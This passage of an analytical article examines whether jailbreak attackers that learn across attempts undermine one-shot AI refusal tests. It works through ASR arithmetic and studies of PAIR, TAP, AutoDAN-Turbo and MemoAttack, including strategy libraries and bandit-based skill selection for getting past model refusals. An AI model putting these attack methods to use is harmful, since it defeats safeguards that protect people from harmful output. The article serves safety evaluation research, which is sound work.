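# Whether red-teaming attackers that learn from experience make one-shot safety evaluations obsolete

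## What a refusal test measures and what it assumes about the attacker

In AI safety, red-teaming means attacking a model to find out where it fails. For large language models, much of this work concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to help with a request its developer meant it to refuse, such as a request for working malware. Researchers try a set of harmful requests on a model and report the share that end in a harmful answer as the attack success rate (ASR). Many safety tests stop after one input per request. Real attackers can try again, change their wording after a refusal, and apply what worked to the next request or the next model. Since 2023, several research groups have measured how much such experience helps attackers. Their results bear on whether a low ASR in a one-try test is still evidence that a model is safe in use.

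### How refusal tests work

After its first round of training, a language model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, so that it declines certain requests. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI also had experts from several fields write inputs that exposed failures in GPT-4, as Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues recount in *Tree of Attacks* (2023). A developer may also add filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs. The target of an attack is either the model alone or the whole deployed system, depending on which the attacker faces.

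Refusal training makes a model tend to refuse harmful requests, but it doesn't guarantee a refusal every time. A model normally writes by drawing each word, or piece of a word, at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The same request can therefore get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on another.

Most results in this field come from two fixed sets of requests. The older is AdvBench, which *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced with 500 harmful instructions, though the version in later use has 520. A model fails an instruction if it makes a reasonable attempt to carry it out. Many AdvBench requests are similar, so later studies often use a selection of 50.

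Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) summarised the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then compiled a broader set of requests, *HarmBench*. It holds 510 requests, 110 of which include an image, and covers areas such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and disinformation. A hundred of the text requests come with a passage of specific context, which makes the answers hard to find elsewhere. Google searches on twenty requests sampled from AdvBench and twenty from the HarmBench requests with context found answers to half of the AdvBench sample and none of the HarmBench sample. A target fails on HarmBench if it clearly tries to help, even if the code it writes does not run, because the test is meant to measure willingness separately from skill. HarmBench also reserves 410 requests for testing and forbids attackers and defenders to tune on them. Read strictly,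 that rule excludes an attacker that learns from one test request and uses the lesson on the next.

A judge, either a person or another model, decides which answers count as harmful, and its mistakes move the score as well.

Despite its name, an attack success rate is usually a share of requests rather than of attacks, though HarmBench's formula does average over individual inputs. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, and add that studies differ in how many attempts they allow before counting a request as a failure. In one published comparison they cite, two attacks on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, scored 89% and 31%. The first attack drew 392 answers to each request and kept the most promising, while the second drew only one, so the figures don't show which attack is stronger.

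### Two meanings of "one-shot"

Chouldechova and colleagues call the 31% a one-shot figure because the judge looked at one answer per request. Before that answer, the attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), ran 500 optimisation steps on each request, using the model's internal gradients to tune a string of characters that it appends to the request. A score based on one answer can therefore reflect extensive optimisation beforehand.

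In a stricter sense, a one-shot evaluation gives the attacker one attempt per request and carries nothing over from one request to the next. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that most safety benchmarks allow only one or a few attempts. They write ASR@1 for the share of requests where a single attempt succeeds and ASR@N for the share where at least one of N attempts succeeds.

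A test can also be one-shot in the sense that it is run only once, before release, however many attempts it allows. The developer publishes the score, and the model then stays in use for months. A team that gives every request a thousand attempts in the week before release and never tests again will miss what attackers learn later. Another team might repeat the test each month with any new attacks, but if it sends each request only once, it will miss what attackers can already achieve through persistence.

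*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) criticises testing a defence against a fixed collection of known jailbreaks that worked on some earlier model when they were published. These attacks are static, meaning they do not change with the target's answers. The collection contains other people's experience with other models, and the defender may have seen all of it.

### What an attacker can carry forward

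The simplest attacker doesn't learn from its attempts. It may send a request once, in plain words or inside a fixed template, or it may send many versions. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) turned the second approach into a general attack by randomly changing a request's letters and capitalization until one version worked.

A refusal gives an attacker information it can use in its next attempt at the same request. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, a method that automates this. A second language model plays the attacker and writes an input. The target answers, and a judge scores the answer. The attacker model then uses the input, answer and score to write a revised input, and the loop repeats until it succeeds or reaches its limit. In the main experiments, PAIR ran up to 30 conversations per request, each with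 at most three inputs, for a maximum of 90 attempts. It succeeded on 88% of 100 requests against the open model Vicuna, 48% against GPT-4 and none against Claude 2.

TAP, the method in *Tree of Attacks*, turns PAIR's single line of revisions into a tree. In each round, the attacker model writes four variations of every input kept from the previous round. An evaluator model discards those that have strayed from the request, the target answers the rest, and the ten best-scoring inputs go on to the next round, for at most ten rounds. On the 50-request AdvBench selection, TAP succeeded on 94% of requests against GPT-4o with an average of about 16 queries each, while PAIR succeeded on 78% with about 40. Without branching, TAP's success rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%.

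PAIR and TAP both search separately for each request and carry nothing over to the next. PAIR starts every request with an empty conversation history, and TAP starts every tree with one. If the attacker model finds on request 12 that a certain kind of framing gets past the target, it begins request 13 without that knowledge and may have to rediscover it. *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes methods whose lessons stay local to one request from methods that reuse lessons across requests.

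An attacker with memory carries information from one attempt to the next. It might store successful inputs, descriptions of strategies, or a tally of what has worked. The attacker in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) chooses from a stock of known jailbreaks and writes no new ones. It learns which to choose using bandit algorithms, which shift their choices towards options that have worked before.

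An attacker can also learn from a model other than the target. It can experiment for as long as it likes on an open model running on its own computers, where nobody else sees the failures, and then use only the finished attack on the target. The 2023 paper that introduced AdvBench tuned character strings on open models and then used them on commercial ones.

Finally, the attacker may know how the defence works. Nasr and colleagues assume this, following a security convention that they trace to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. They note that defences against adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a classifier err) have repeatedly failed against attackers who adapted to them.

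An attacker can have any combination of these kinds of experience. It can know the defence in detail but remember nothing between requests, or have a large memory but only one attempt per request. The one-attempt limit stops it from using feedback on the current request, but it can still use everything it has learned elsewhere.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let pᵢ be the chance that one attempt on request *i* succeeds. The one-shot ASR is the average of the pᵢ over all requests. Now let the attacker make *k* attempts, each independent of the others and each with the same chance. All of them fail with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, and the ASR after *k* attempts is

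ASR(k) = average over requests of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.

The one-shot ASR depends only on the average of the pᵢ, while the ASR after many attempts also depends on how the pᵢ vary across requests. The table shows this for three hypothetical models that all score 1% on one attempt.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: every request has a 1% chance | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| B: 1% of requests always succeed, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |
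| C: 10% of requests have a 10% chance, the rest none | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |

A one-shot evaluation cannot distinguish these models, even though Model B has a small, fixed vulnerability that a developer could find and fix, while Model A will eventually give way on any request. They also mark the lowest and highest success rates that repeated attempts can reach for a given one-shot ASR. Because 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ rises more slowly as p grows, spreading the same average p unevenly across requests can only lower the overall success rate. A model with a true one-shot ASR of 1% will therefore have an ASR between 1% and 63% after 100 independent attempts with a static attack. Repetition alone cannot explain a result clearly above 63%.

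Real systems show the same effect. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave an attacker 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. On one target, a defence that stopped 99.8% of single attempts failed at least once on 12 requests, and a defence that stopped only 95.6% failed at least once on 10. If the failures had been spread evenly across all requests, the formula would give about 18 and 99. The second defence failed more often, but on the same few requests each time.

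Chouldechova and colleagues changed how the chance of success was spread across requests while keeping the model the same. They drew 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests from Llama 2 chat models under 49 different sampling settings. The one-shot ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 draws climbed as the temperature rose. Higher temperature had lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above zero, which makes at least one success in 49 draws much more likely.

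Plain repetition can be enough to break a model that looks perfect. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak. In their main benchmark none succeeded. When they asked for 100 answers to each request, in the same words and at an ordinary temperature of 0.8, half of the requests produced at least one answer that a judge model scored as harmful. (A cruder judge, which only looked for refusal phrases, put the figure at 100%.)

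Some tests remove this effect by design. HarmBench assumes that the target always picks the most likely next word, and the PAIR and TAP experiments set the target's temperature to zero where they could. Under that setting an unchanged input should always get the same answer, so pᵢ is 0 or 1 and repetition adds nothing, as with Model B. This makes results easier to reproduce but hides a weakness that an attacker will find wherever the deployed model samples its answers. It can also mislead researchers. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports that in an early version of its pipeline, the hundred attempts of one attack were one attempt copied a hundred times, because neither the input nor the target's sampling varied.

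The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, one that alters characters at random and one that uses a model trained to write adversarial endings. Random alteration had the lower attack success rate after one attempt but the higher rate after 15.

Researchers still disagree about how the ASR grows over very many attempts. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* fitted a power law, in which the negative logarithm of the ASR falls as a fixed power of the number of attempts. Under the formula, however, the chance that every attempt on a single request fails shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference with data from 159 HarmBench requests. The average follows a power law when enough requests have success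 chances very close to zero, because these keep the average down long after attacks on the rest have succeeded. Llama 3 8B had no such group, since attacks on every request succeeded within the budget, and its curve rose faster than a power law. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, accepts the averaging but argues from a different distribution of chances that the exponent changes as attempts increase, so there is no clean power law to extrapolate. The disagreement matters to a developer who has measured 100 attempts and wants to predict the result of 10,000. Both sides agree that the forecast depends on the hardest requests, about which a one-shot test gives almost no information.

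If an attacker needs harmful help reliably, not just once, a stricter measure is more relevant. *The Great Pretender* (2026) requires all *k* attempts to succeed, which gives the average of pᵢᵏ. By that measure, Model B still scores 1% at 100 attempts, while Model A scores practically zero.

### When the chance itself rises

So far the pᵢ have stayed fixed, as they do for a static attack, but an attacker that learns can raise them. If each attempt at a request has a 1% chance of success, an attacker with 20 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. If the attacker learns enough from ten failures to raise the chance to 5% for the other ten attempts, the probability is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ × 0.95¹⁰, or 46%. A one-shot evaluation gives 1% in both cases.

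The 46% does not by itself prove that the attacker learned, since a static attack with a constant 3% chance of success per attempt also reaches 46% in 20 attempts. Tracking the success rate across attempts helps, but differences in difficulty between requests can hide learning. In Model C, the attack succeeds on the easy requests first. After ten attempts, the success rate on the remaining requests has dropped from 1% to under 0.4%, although the attack has not changed. An attacker could therefore improve steadily and still show a constant success rate. A rising rate on the remaining requests is better evidence of learning, because a static attack with fixed chances cannot produce it.

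It also matters whether the attacker learned its lesson on this request or an earlier one. Feedback raises the chance of success from one attempt to the next within a request, while memory raises it before the first attempt. If the attacker in the example had learned its lesson on an earlier request, its first attempt on this one would have a 5% chance of working, five times what it would otherwise be, and it would succeed within 20 attempts with probability 64%. This difference shows up in a learning curve, which plots the success rate, or the resources used per success, against the number of requests the attacker has already worked on. For a per-request search, the curve should stay level, apart from chance and differences between requests.

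Published success rates are seldom this easy to break down. PAIR learns from feedback, but its conversations have three inputs each, so none has more than two refusals to learn from, and 30 of the 90 possible attempts are opening inputs that use no feedback at all. Chao and colleagues found that many short conversations generally worked well. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that 90 independent attempts, each with a constant 1% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 60% of the time without any learning. Chouldechova and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by taking 160 requests from a study of 17 jailbreak methods and sending each one, unaltered, 50 times to Llama 2 7B at a high temperature. At least one answer was judged harmful for 83% of the requests, compared with the 88% that the earlier study had reported for its best jailbreak on that model. The two studies used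 different judges, and some of the requests were hardly harmful to begin with, so the five-point gap means little, but the result shows how much an attacker can gain from repetition alone. To interpret a high success rate for an attacker with memory, readers need to know how much of the rise over a one-shot score comes from more tries, how much from feedback on the current request, and how much from what the attacker remembered.

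## AutoDAN-Turbo, an attacker that keeps a library of strategies

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attacker with memory. Unlike PAIR and TAP, which keep nothing between requests, it identifies why one attempt did better than another, stores the difference as a strategy, and gives that strategy to the attacker model on later requests. It needs only the text of the target's answers, so it can attack a commercial model through the interface that customers use.

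### How the library works

AutoDAN-Turbo runs an attacker, a target and a scorer that rates each answer in a loop like PAIR's. Another language model, the summariser, turns the record of attempts into strategies. Liu and colleagues define a strategy as text that raises the scorer's rating when the attacker adds it to an input. The summariser compares two attempts at the same request and describes what the higher-scoring one has that the other lacks. The library entry contains a name, a short definition and the higher-scoring input as an example. The system also gives the summariser the names and definitions already in the library, so that it does not record the same strategy twice.

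The system files each strategy under the target's answer to the weaker attempt. An embedding model converts that answer into a list of numbers, and answers with similar meanings get similar lists. This method assumes that a change to the input that once got past a certain kind of refusal may also get past a similar one. After each new answer, the system finds the entries filed under the most similar answers and keeps those that raised the score most. If the best of them raised it by more than 5 points, the attacker must use that strategy. If the gains were between 2 and 5 points, it may combine several. If they were all below 2, the system prompts the attacker to avoid these strategies and try something else.

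AutoDAN-Turbo uses feedback differently from PAIR. The attacker's new instructions contain the request and the retrieved strategies but not the failed attempt, so a refusal affects the next input only by influencing which strategies are retrieved.

On the first attempt at a request, the attacker has no answer to match against the library, so it writes its input without a strategy, even when the library is full. The library starts to help on the second attempt, so in a strict one-shot evaluation AutoDAN-Turbo would do no better than its attacker model does unaided.

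The library grows in two stages. In the warm-up, the attacker starts with an empty library and makes up to 150 attempts at each of 50 requests. The summariser then compares randomly chosen pairs of attempts. In the second stage, which Liu and colleagues call lifelong learning, the attacker goes through a larger set of requests several times. It now retrieves strategies from the library, and the summariser compares each attempt with the one before it. The attacker stops working on a request when the score reaches 8.5 or after 150 attempts. For the final test, the system freezes the library and goes through the requests once more.

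### The results of 2024

AutoDAN-Turbo's best-known result is against GPT-4-1106-turbo, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. It succeeded on 88.5% of the 400 text requests in HarmBench with Llama 3 70B as attacker and summariser, and on 83.8% with the much smaller Gemma 7B in both roles. Rainbow Teaming, a method that generates attacks from eight predefined strategies, came second with 51.7%, followed by TAP with 35.8% and PAIR with 31.6%. Across eight targets, AutoDAN-Turbo averaged 57.7% and Rainbow Teaming 33.1%. The 74.3% higher success rate reported in the abstract is the relative difference between these averages, which are about 25 percentage points apart.

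Other targets were harder to attack. The ASR on Llama 2 7B was between 34% and 37%, depending on the attacker model. On Claude 2.1 it was 1.6%, slightly below the 2.0% for HarmBench's plain requests with no attack.

These results also depend on the judge. The figures come from HarmBench's classifier, which checks only whether an answer is harmful and relevant. Liu and colleagues also used StrongREJECT, which grades the quality of each harmful answer from 0 to 1. AutoDAN-Turbo averaged 0.25 across the eight targets, compared with 0.13 for the best baseline. HarmBench's classifier counted 57.7% of requests as successes, so those answers can have averaged no more than about 0.43 on StrongREJECT.

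Liu and colleagues also tested seven human-designed strategies from academic papers. Adding these to the empty library at the start raised the ASR on GPT-4-1106-turbo from 88.5% to 90.2%. Adding them after 3,000 iterations without a new strategy raised it to 93.4%, which they attribute to the larger number of combinations that a full library allows. The gain is less certain with Gemma as the attacker. The ASR rose from 73.8% to 81.9%, but the main comparison lists 83.8% for what appears to be the same system without human strategies.

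The learning stage also allows a rough comparison of the system's performance during and after learning. When Gemma attacked Llama 3 70B, the first ten queries per request gave an ASR of 11.3%, about the same as the best baseline's 10.6%. With the finished library, the ASR was 63.8%, and successful attacks took 3.9 queries on average. For the average to be that low, at least 71% of the successes must have come within ten queries, so at least about 45% of all requests succeeded within that limit. The attacker had clearly become much faster, but it had already worked on every one of those requests before the test.

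### Requests used for both learning and testing

The 50 warm-up requests came from a separate set that Chao and colleagues had used for PAIR. The lifelong stage then ran through the 400 HarmBench requests five times, and the final test used the same 400 again. The 88.5% therefore measures how well the system attacks requests it has already worked on, even though HarmBench bans tuning.

This overlap could help the attacker directly. Each strategy comes with an example, the full text of an input that did well on some request. Liu and colleagues also report a temperature of zero throughout. If that included the attacker, its first attempt at a request and the target's answer would be the same in the test as in the learning rounds. The closest match in the library could then be an entry from the same request, including an input that had worked.

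Copying cannot explain most of the result, though. The library behind the 88.5% held 56 strategies with one example each, so its examples cover at most 56 requests, while the attack succeeded on about 354. The attacker may still have benefited from strategies that the summariser derived from closely related requests in the same benchmark.

A second experiment tests this better. Liu and colleagues used the library built on HarmBench to attack requests from four other collections, and the ASR fell by less than 4%. This is good evidence that the strategies are not tied to particular requests. However, the 50 warm-up requests may have come from AdvBench, which is one of the four collections, and harmful requests are similar across benchmarks.

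### Moving the library to other models

To test transfer between models, Liu and colleagues ran the system on Llama 2 7B and collected a library of 21 strategies. They froze this library and used it against other targets, still with HarmBench requests. With Llama 2 7B as the attacker, the ASR was 27.5% on Llama 2 7B itself, 39.2% on Llama 3 8B and 48.0% on Gemini Pro.

The library did better on models it was not built on, possibly because the targets differ in how easily they comply. In HarmBench's results, Gemini Pro gave harmful answers to 18% of plain requests and Llama 2 7B to 0.8%. Measuring the library's contribution on Gemini Pro would require the same attacker's score on that model without the library.

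The ASR depended heavily on the attacker model. With the same 21 strategies and Gemini Pro as the target, it rose from 48.0% to 64.4% when Llama 3 70B replaced Llama 2 7B as the attacker. Letting the library keep growing on the new targets added less than 5 points in every combination. With Llama 2 7B as the attacker, the library gained no strategies on any of the six new targets, and the ASR hardly changed. A stored strategy is a short description that the attacker still has to turn into a convincing input, and stronger models do this better.

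### What the comparison could not isolate

Liu and colleagues gave the baselines as many total iterations as AutoDAN-Turbo, counting those in its learning stage, so extra tries do not explain its lead. But AutoDAN-Turbo also differs from PAIR and TAP in the instructions it gives the attacker, how it responds to a refusal, and its use of named strategies. The main experiments include no run of AutoDAN-Turbo without its library, so they cannot separate the effect of memory from the effects of these other differences.

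Rainbow Teaming came second and beat PAIR and TAP on average, using eight strategies that people had supplied before the test began. Part of AutoDAN-Turbo's advantage may therefore come from having explicit strategies, whether or not it discovered them through experience. A fair control would give the same attacker a fixed list of good strategies and prevent it from learning.

The reported efficiency is similarly incomplete. Successful attacks took 6.7 queries on average in the test, compared with about 52 for PAIR and TAP, but these averages exclude failed attacks and all the queries used to build the library. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran AutoDAN-Turbo on newer models in *AutoRedTeamer* and counted about 60,000 queries outside the test. An attacker who plans only a handful of requests would therefore be better off with PAIR. The queries used to build the library would matter little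 to an attacker who plans thousands of requests or downloads somebody else's library.

The same run is also an outside check on AutoDAN-Turbo's success rates. On 240 HarmBench requests, its success rate was 76% against GPT-4o and 67% against Llama 3.1 70B, but only 2% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Other ways to store experience

Other research groups built attackers with different kinds of memory, and some did test their systems with the memory removed. The earliest of these, *RedAgent* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2024), slightly predates AutoDAN-Turbo. It stores successful attempts with tags for the type of request, the request itself, the input, the strategy and the score. A planning model reads these records before it chooses an approach, and a short-term memory holds feedback from the last few attempts.

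Xu and colleagues varied how many past attempts the long-term memory could hold, with GPT-3.5 as the target. The ASR was 60% with no entries, 52% with one, 76% with ten and 92% with 25, but only 72% with 50. They suggest that too many entries overload the planning model, which receives them all as text. The success rates are all multiples of two points, which fits the 50 requests in their main test set. With so few requests, chance alone could shift a score by ten points or more. The rise from 60% to 92% is probably real, but the best memory size is much less certain. Removing the two tags that describe the request left the ASR at 92% but raised the average number of queries per success from 4.7 to 9.

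AutoRedTeamer, the system of Zhou and colleagues, records how often each attack in its toolbox has succeeded, how many queries it took, and which combinations of attacks work. A language model uses this record, along with similar past cases, to choose the next attack. A second agent expands the toolbox by searching for recent research papers on jailbreaks, writing code for promising methods, and testing them on some HarmBench requests before adding them. The system began with four human-made attacks and added eight more this way.

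With GPT-4o as the target, AutoRedTeamer succeeded on 69% of requests with its memory, 43% without it and 12% when it picked attacks at random. These results isolate the effect of memory much better than a comparison with other methods does. But the 43% is lower than the 53% that PAIR, one of the attacks in its toolbox, achieved on GPT-4o by itself, so part of memory's benefit was to keep the system from choosing attacks worse than one it already had. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AutoRedTeamer reached 28%, far above AutoDAN-Turbo's 2%, but a single jailbreak written by a human expert reached 14% without any learning. Access to other people's attacks probably accounts for much of AutoRedTeamer's lead over AutoDAN-Turbo.

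*Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes GALA, an attacker that keeps some lessons for later requests and uses others only on the current one. It holds conversations of up to five turns and starts with six human-made tactics. After a success, it may add a new tactic or revise its notes on which tactics suit which kinds of request, and it carries these lessons over to later requests. After a failure, it works out how to improve the wording, but it uses that advice only when it retries the same request, because fixes to wording may not generalise.

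Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of learning on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 requests. The ASR was 80% with neither, 83% with either one alone and 87% with both. Memory across requests added three or four successes, which could easily be chance, though the 80% baseline also left little room for memory to show an effect. Replacing the attacker model with the weaker GPT-3.5 had a far larger effect, lowering the ASR from 87% to 51%.

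*RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to coding agents, which write and run programs. Its attacker starts with an empty memory and works through the test cases in order. It stores only successes, each with a full record of the tools it used and a short reflection on what worked. For a new case, it retrieves the three most similar records, favoring short ones. Guo and colleagues run the target's code in an isolated environment and check whether it did the intended damage, so an attack does not succeed just because the target agrees to help.

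RedCodeAgent succeeded in 72% of 810 test cases against one open coding agent. Sending the requests unaltered succeeded in 55%, and the best single jailbreak method reached 59% even with three rounds of attempts. But RedCodeAgent could take up to 35 steps per case, so this difference also reflects persistence and a choice of several tools. In separate tests, Guo and colleagues found that the memory was necessary, but that filling it in advance or changing the order of the successes made little difference. If more experience kept helping, an attacker that starts with a full memory should clearly outperform one that starts with none, so the benefit of memory in RedCodeAgent probably comes from its first few successes.

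## MemoAttack, a measurement of what memory adds

In May 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues presented a larger test of memory than RedAgent's or GALA's. Their attacker, MemoAttack, keeps named skills and a record of how well each has worked. They removed the memory and left the attacker model, the judge, the requests and the search budget unchanged. The attack success rate on 150 requests to the open model Qwen3.5 fell from 93.3% to 72.0%.

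### Skills on probation

MemoAttack searches much as TAP does. In each of up to five rounds, its attacker model writes four new versions of each of the four best inputs so far, for a maximum of 80 attempts per request. This count includes off-topic drafts that the system discards before sending, so the target receives fewer. A judge model scores every answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counts as a success. Before each new input, a controller program selects which skills to offer the attacker model.

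A skill is a written description of how to recast a request. It has a name, a rationale, a plan, notes on when it applies, and examples of earlier inputs. The attacker model receives this text with at most three of the examples, chosen for their similarity to the current request. It does not receive the skill's success record, which only the controller uses.

The system builds its first skills by practicing on requests set aside for this purpose. It works without any named skills until it has succeeded on 50 requests. It keeps each rewrite that closed at least 15% of the remaining gap to a perfect score, provided the request eventually succeeded. It then condenses these rewrites into general skills.

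After practice, the controller can reuse a skill, have the attacker model alter one, or ask for a new one. New and altered skills start on probation. The controller promotes those that work, rejects those that don't, and retires established skills that later perform poorly. It sometimes retries a retired skill and can reinstate it. In a log covering 232 requests, the system registered 732 skills, and the controller promoted 80 of them and rejected 354.

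### Choosing between proven and untried skills

An attacker that always picks the skill with the best record may never find out that a newer one is better. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after slot machines with unknown payouts. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with three actions. The first has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 tries, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in five. Always choosing the action with the best record means never trying the third again, although it could be the best. Choosing at random wastes tries on the second, which is almost certainly worse than the first.

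Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, handles this by giving each action a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible success rate is. With no evidence, the usual starting point is Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Each success adds 1 to the first number and each failure adds 1 to the second. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the distribution is

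Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), with mean (1 + s) / (2 + s + f).

This updated distribution is called the posterior. To choose an action, the algorithm draws one random value from each posterior and takes the action with the highest draw. The posterior narrows as an action's record grows, so draws for an action with a long record stay close to its average, while an action with little or no record sometimes draws a high value and gets picked. In the example, Thompson sampling picks the action with 600 successes about 82% of the time, the one with two successes in five about 18% of the time, and the remaining one almost never.

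MemoAttack keeps two such posteriors for each skill, one for final successes (weighted 0.45) and one for progress towards a higher score (weighted 0.55). The controller favours skills that suit the current request and have done well recently, and penalises those it has just used or uses too often. An altered skill inherits a small, discounted part of its parent's record.

### Comparison with other attackers

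Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared MemoAttack with three other attackers on 150 AdvBench requests. The targets were three open-weight models: Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a model from MiniMax's M2 series, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. All the attackers used the same attacker model, the same judge and a limit of 80 attempts. TAP, from Mehrotra and colleagues, has no memory across requests, while AutoDAN-Turbo uses its strategy library.

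*Graph of Attacks with Pruning* (GAP; Schwartz, Bespalov and colleagues, 2025) falls between these two designs. It uses TAP's tree search and adds a store of successful attempts that carries over from one request to the next. The attacker model receives the ten best entries whenever it writes a new input. GAP has no named skills and no statistics on which entries help.

The table gives each attacker's ASR over requests, with the mean number of attempts per request in brackets. A failed request counts as 80 attempts.

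| Attacker | Kimi K2.5 | MiniMax M2 series | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 54.7% (52.0) | 57.3% (49.5) | 52.7% (54.3) |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.3% (32.6) | 78.0% (29.5) | 81.3% (27.2) |
| GAP | 84.7% (26.0) | 86.7% (22.9) | 78.7% (31.0) |
| MemoAttack | 95.3% (13.9) | 96.7% (9.3) | 93.3% (16.6) |

Every attacker with memory beat TAP by more than 20 points on every target. GAP beat AutoDAN-Turbo on two of the three targets and trailed it by only four requests on Qwen3.5, so AutoDAN-Turbo's library of strategies did not guarantee an advantage over GAP's plain list of successful attempts. Schwartz and colleagues had left AutoDAN-Turbo out of their comparison because of its long warm-up. In the MemoAttack comparison, AutoDAN-Turbo, GAP and MemoAttack all finished their preparation before the count began.

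GAP's original results also suggest that a simple store helps a lot. In a test on 50 AdvBench requests with the same attacker model as TAP, GAP raised the average ASR across three older targets from 82.7% to 94.7% and cut average queries from 19.1 to 10.8. GAP's best-known figure, 98.7%, comes from a version with a much larger attacker model, so it mixes the effect of memory with that of the larger model.

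### Removing the memory

The comparison between systems has the same weakness, since MemoAttack differs from TAP in more than its memory. To separate the effects of MemoAttack's parts, Zhang, Wang and colleagues switched them off one at a time and attacked Qwen3.5 again with the same 150 requests.

| Version of MemoAttack | ASR within 80 attempts | ASR within 20 attempts | Mean attempts per request |
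|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 93.3% | 90.0% | 16.59 |
| Cannot alter or invent skills | 86.0% | 50.0% | 27.97 |
| No probation or retirement | 82.0% | 38.7% | 31.80 |
| Chooses skills at random | 78.7% | 25.3% | 37.50 |
| No memory | 72.0% | 20.7% | 40.72 |

The gap between the complete attacker and the one without memory is very unlikely to be due to chance. The two versions had different outcomes on 36 requests, and the complete version succeeded on 34 of those. If memory made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would occur about once in 50 million trials.

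The benefit of memory depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Memory adds 21 points with 80 attempts per request, but 69 points with 20. Extra attempts can partly make up for a lack of memory, so the two attackers look more alike when a test allows more of them. The difference narrows again with very few attempts, because the complete attacker succeeded on only a third of requests within ten attempts. Even with its experience, this attacker would therefore have scored at most 33% in a one-shot evaluation.

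Without memory, MemoAttack still beat TAP on Qwen3.5 by 19 points, 72.0% to 52.7%, so something else in its design must account for that difference. Attributing the complete system's whole lead over TAP to memory would put memory's effect at about 41 points, nearly double the 21 that the ablation supports.

Storing skills helped little when the attacker chose among them at random. That version succeeded on ten more requests than the memoryless one, a difference that could be luck, and its successes took just as many attempts, about 26 on average. The benefit seems to come from knowing which skills have worked and when to use them. The log partly supports this. An input led directly to success 28% of the time when the controller reused a skill, 14% when it called for an altered one and 10% when it called for a new one. However, the controller is more likely to call for a new skill when the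 search has stalled, so reuse has the advantage of being tried in easier situations.

Like the AutoDAN-Turbo experiments, the ablation lacks a control with a fixed list of good strategies. The version that could not change or invent skills comes closest. It still achieved about two-thirds of the full gain in ASR using only the skills from practice. But those skills came from experience with jailbreaks, and the controller kept updating their records.

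Another version of the paper includes a smaller ablation on Kimi K2.5, in which the ASR over 72 requests was 98.6% with memory and 81.9% without it. The effect is therefore not limited to Qwen3.5, although its size is uncertain. On Qwen3.5, the memoryless attacker's ASR had a standard deviation of 12 points across three groups of 50 requests, so a test on only one group could have given a very different result.

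### The learning curve over 400 requests

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also ran the complete attacker, after practice, through 400 requests to Qwen3.5 in sequence and let it update its memory throughout. It averaged 19.74 attempts per request over the first 50 requests and 10.92 over the last 50, a fall of 45%.

From the paper's running totals, the average was 17.3 attempts for requests 51 to 100, 16.1 for requests 101 to 200, and 11.0 for the final 200. Requests 201 to 350 already averaged 11.05, so the last 50 brought almost no further gain. The attacker may have learned most of what it could about this target by then.

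An average over fifty requests is noisy, because a single failure at 80 attempts raises it by about 1.4. Six or seven fewer failures would produce the whole fall from 19.74 to 10.92. The averages for the two halves of the run are less noisy, at 17.3 attempts per request in the first 200 and 11.0 in the last 200. That difference is too large for a few unlucky requests to explain.

The curve still comes from one target and one order of requests. Shuffling protects against a deliberate ordering from hard to easy, but the later requests could have been somewhat easier by chance. Running the memoryless attacker through the same sequence would test this. The test pool also held only 300 requests, so at least 100 of the 400 in this run must have come from elsewhere in AdvBench. The 120 AdvBench requests outside both the test and practice pools could have supplied them, but if the run reused practice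 requests instead, its later results would be too favourable.

### When practice pays for itself

Practice on Qwen3.5 took 1,145 attempts. After that, the complete attacker used 16.59 attempts per request and the memoryless one 40.72, a saving of 24.13. The practice therefore pays for itself after

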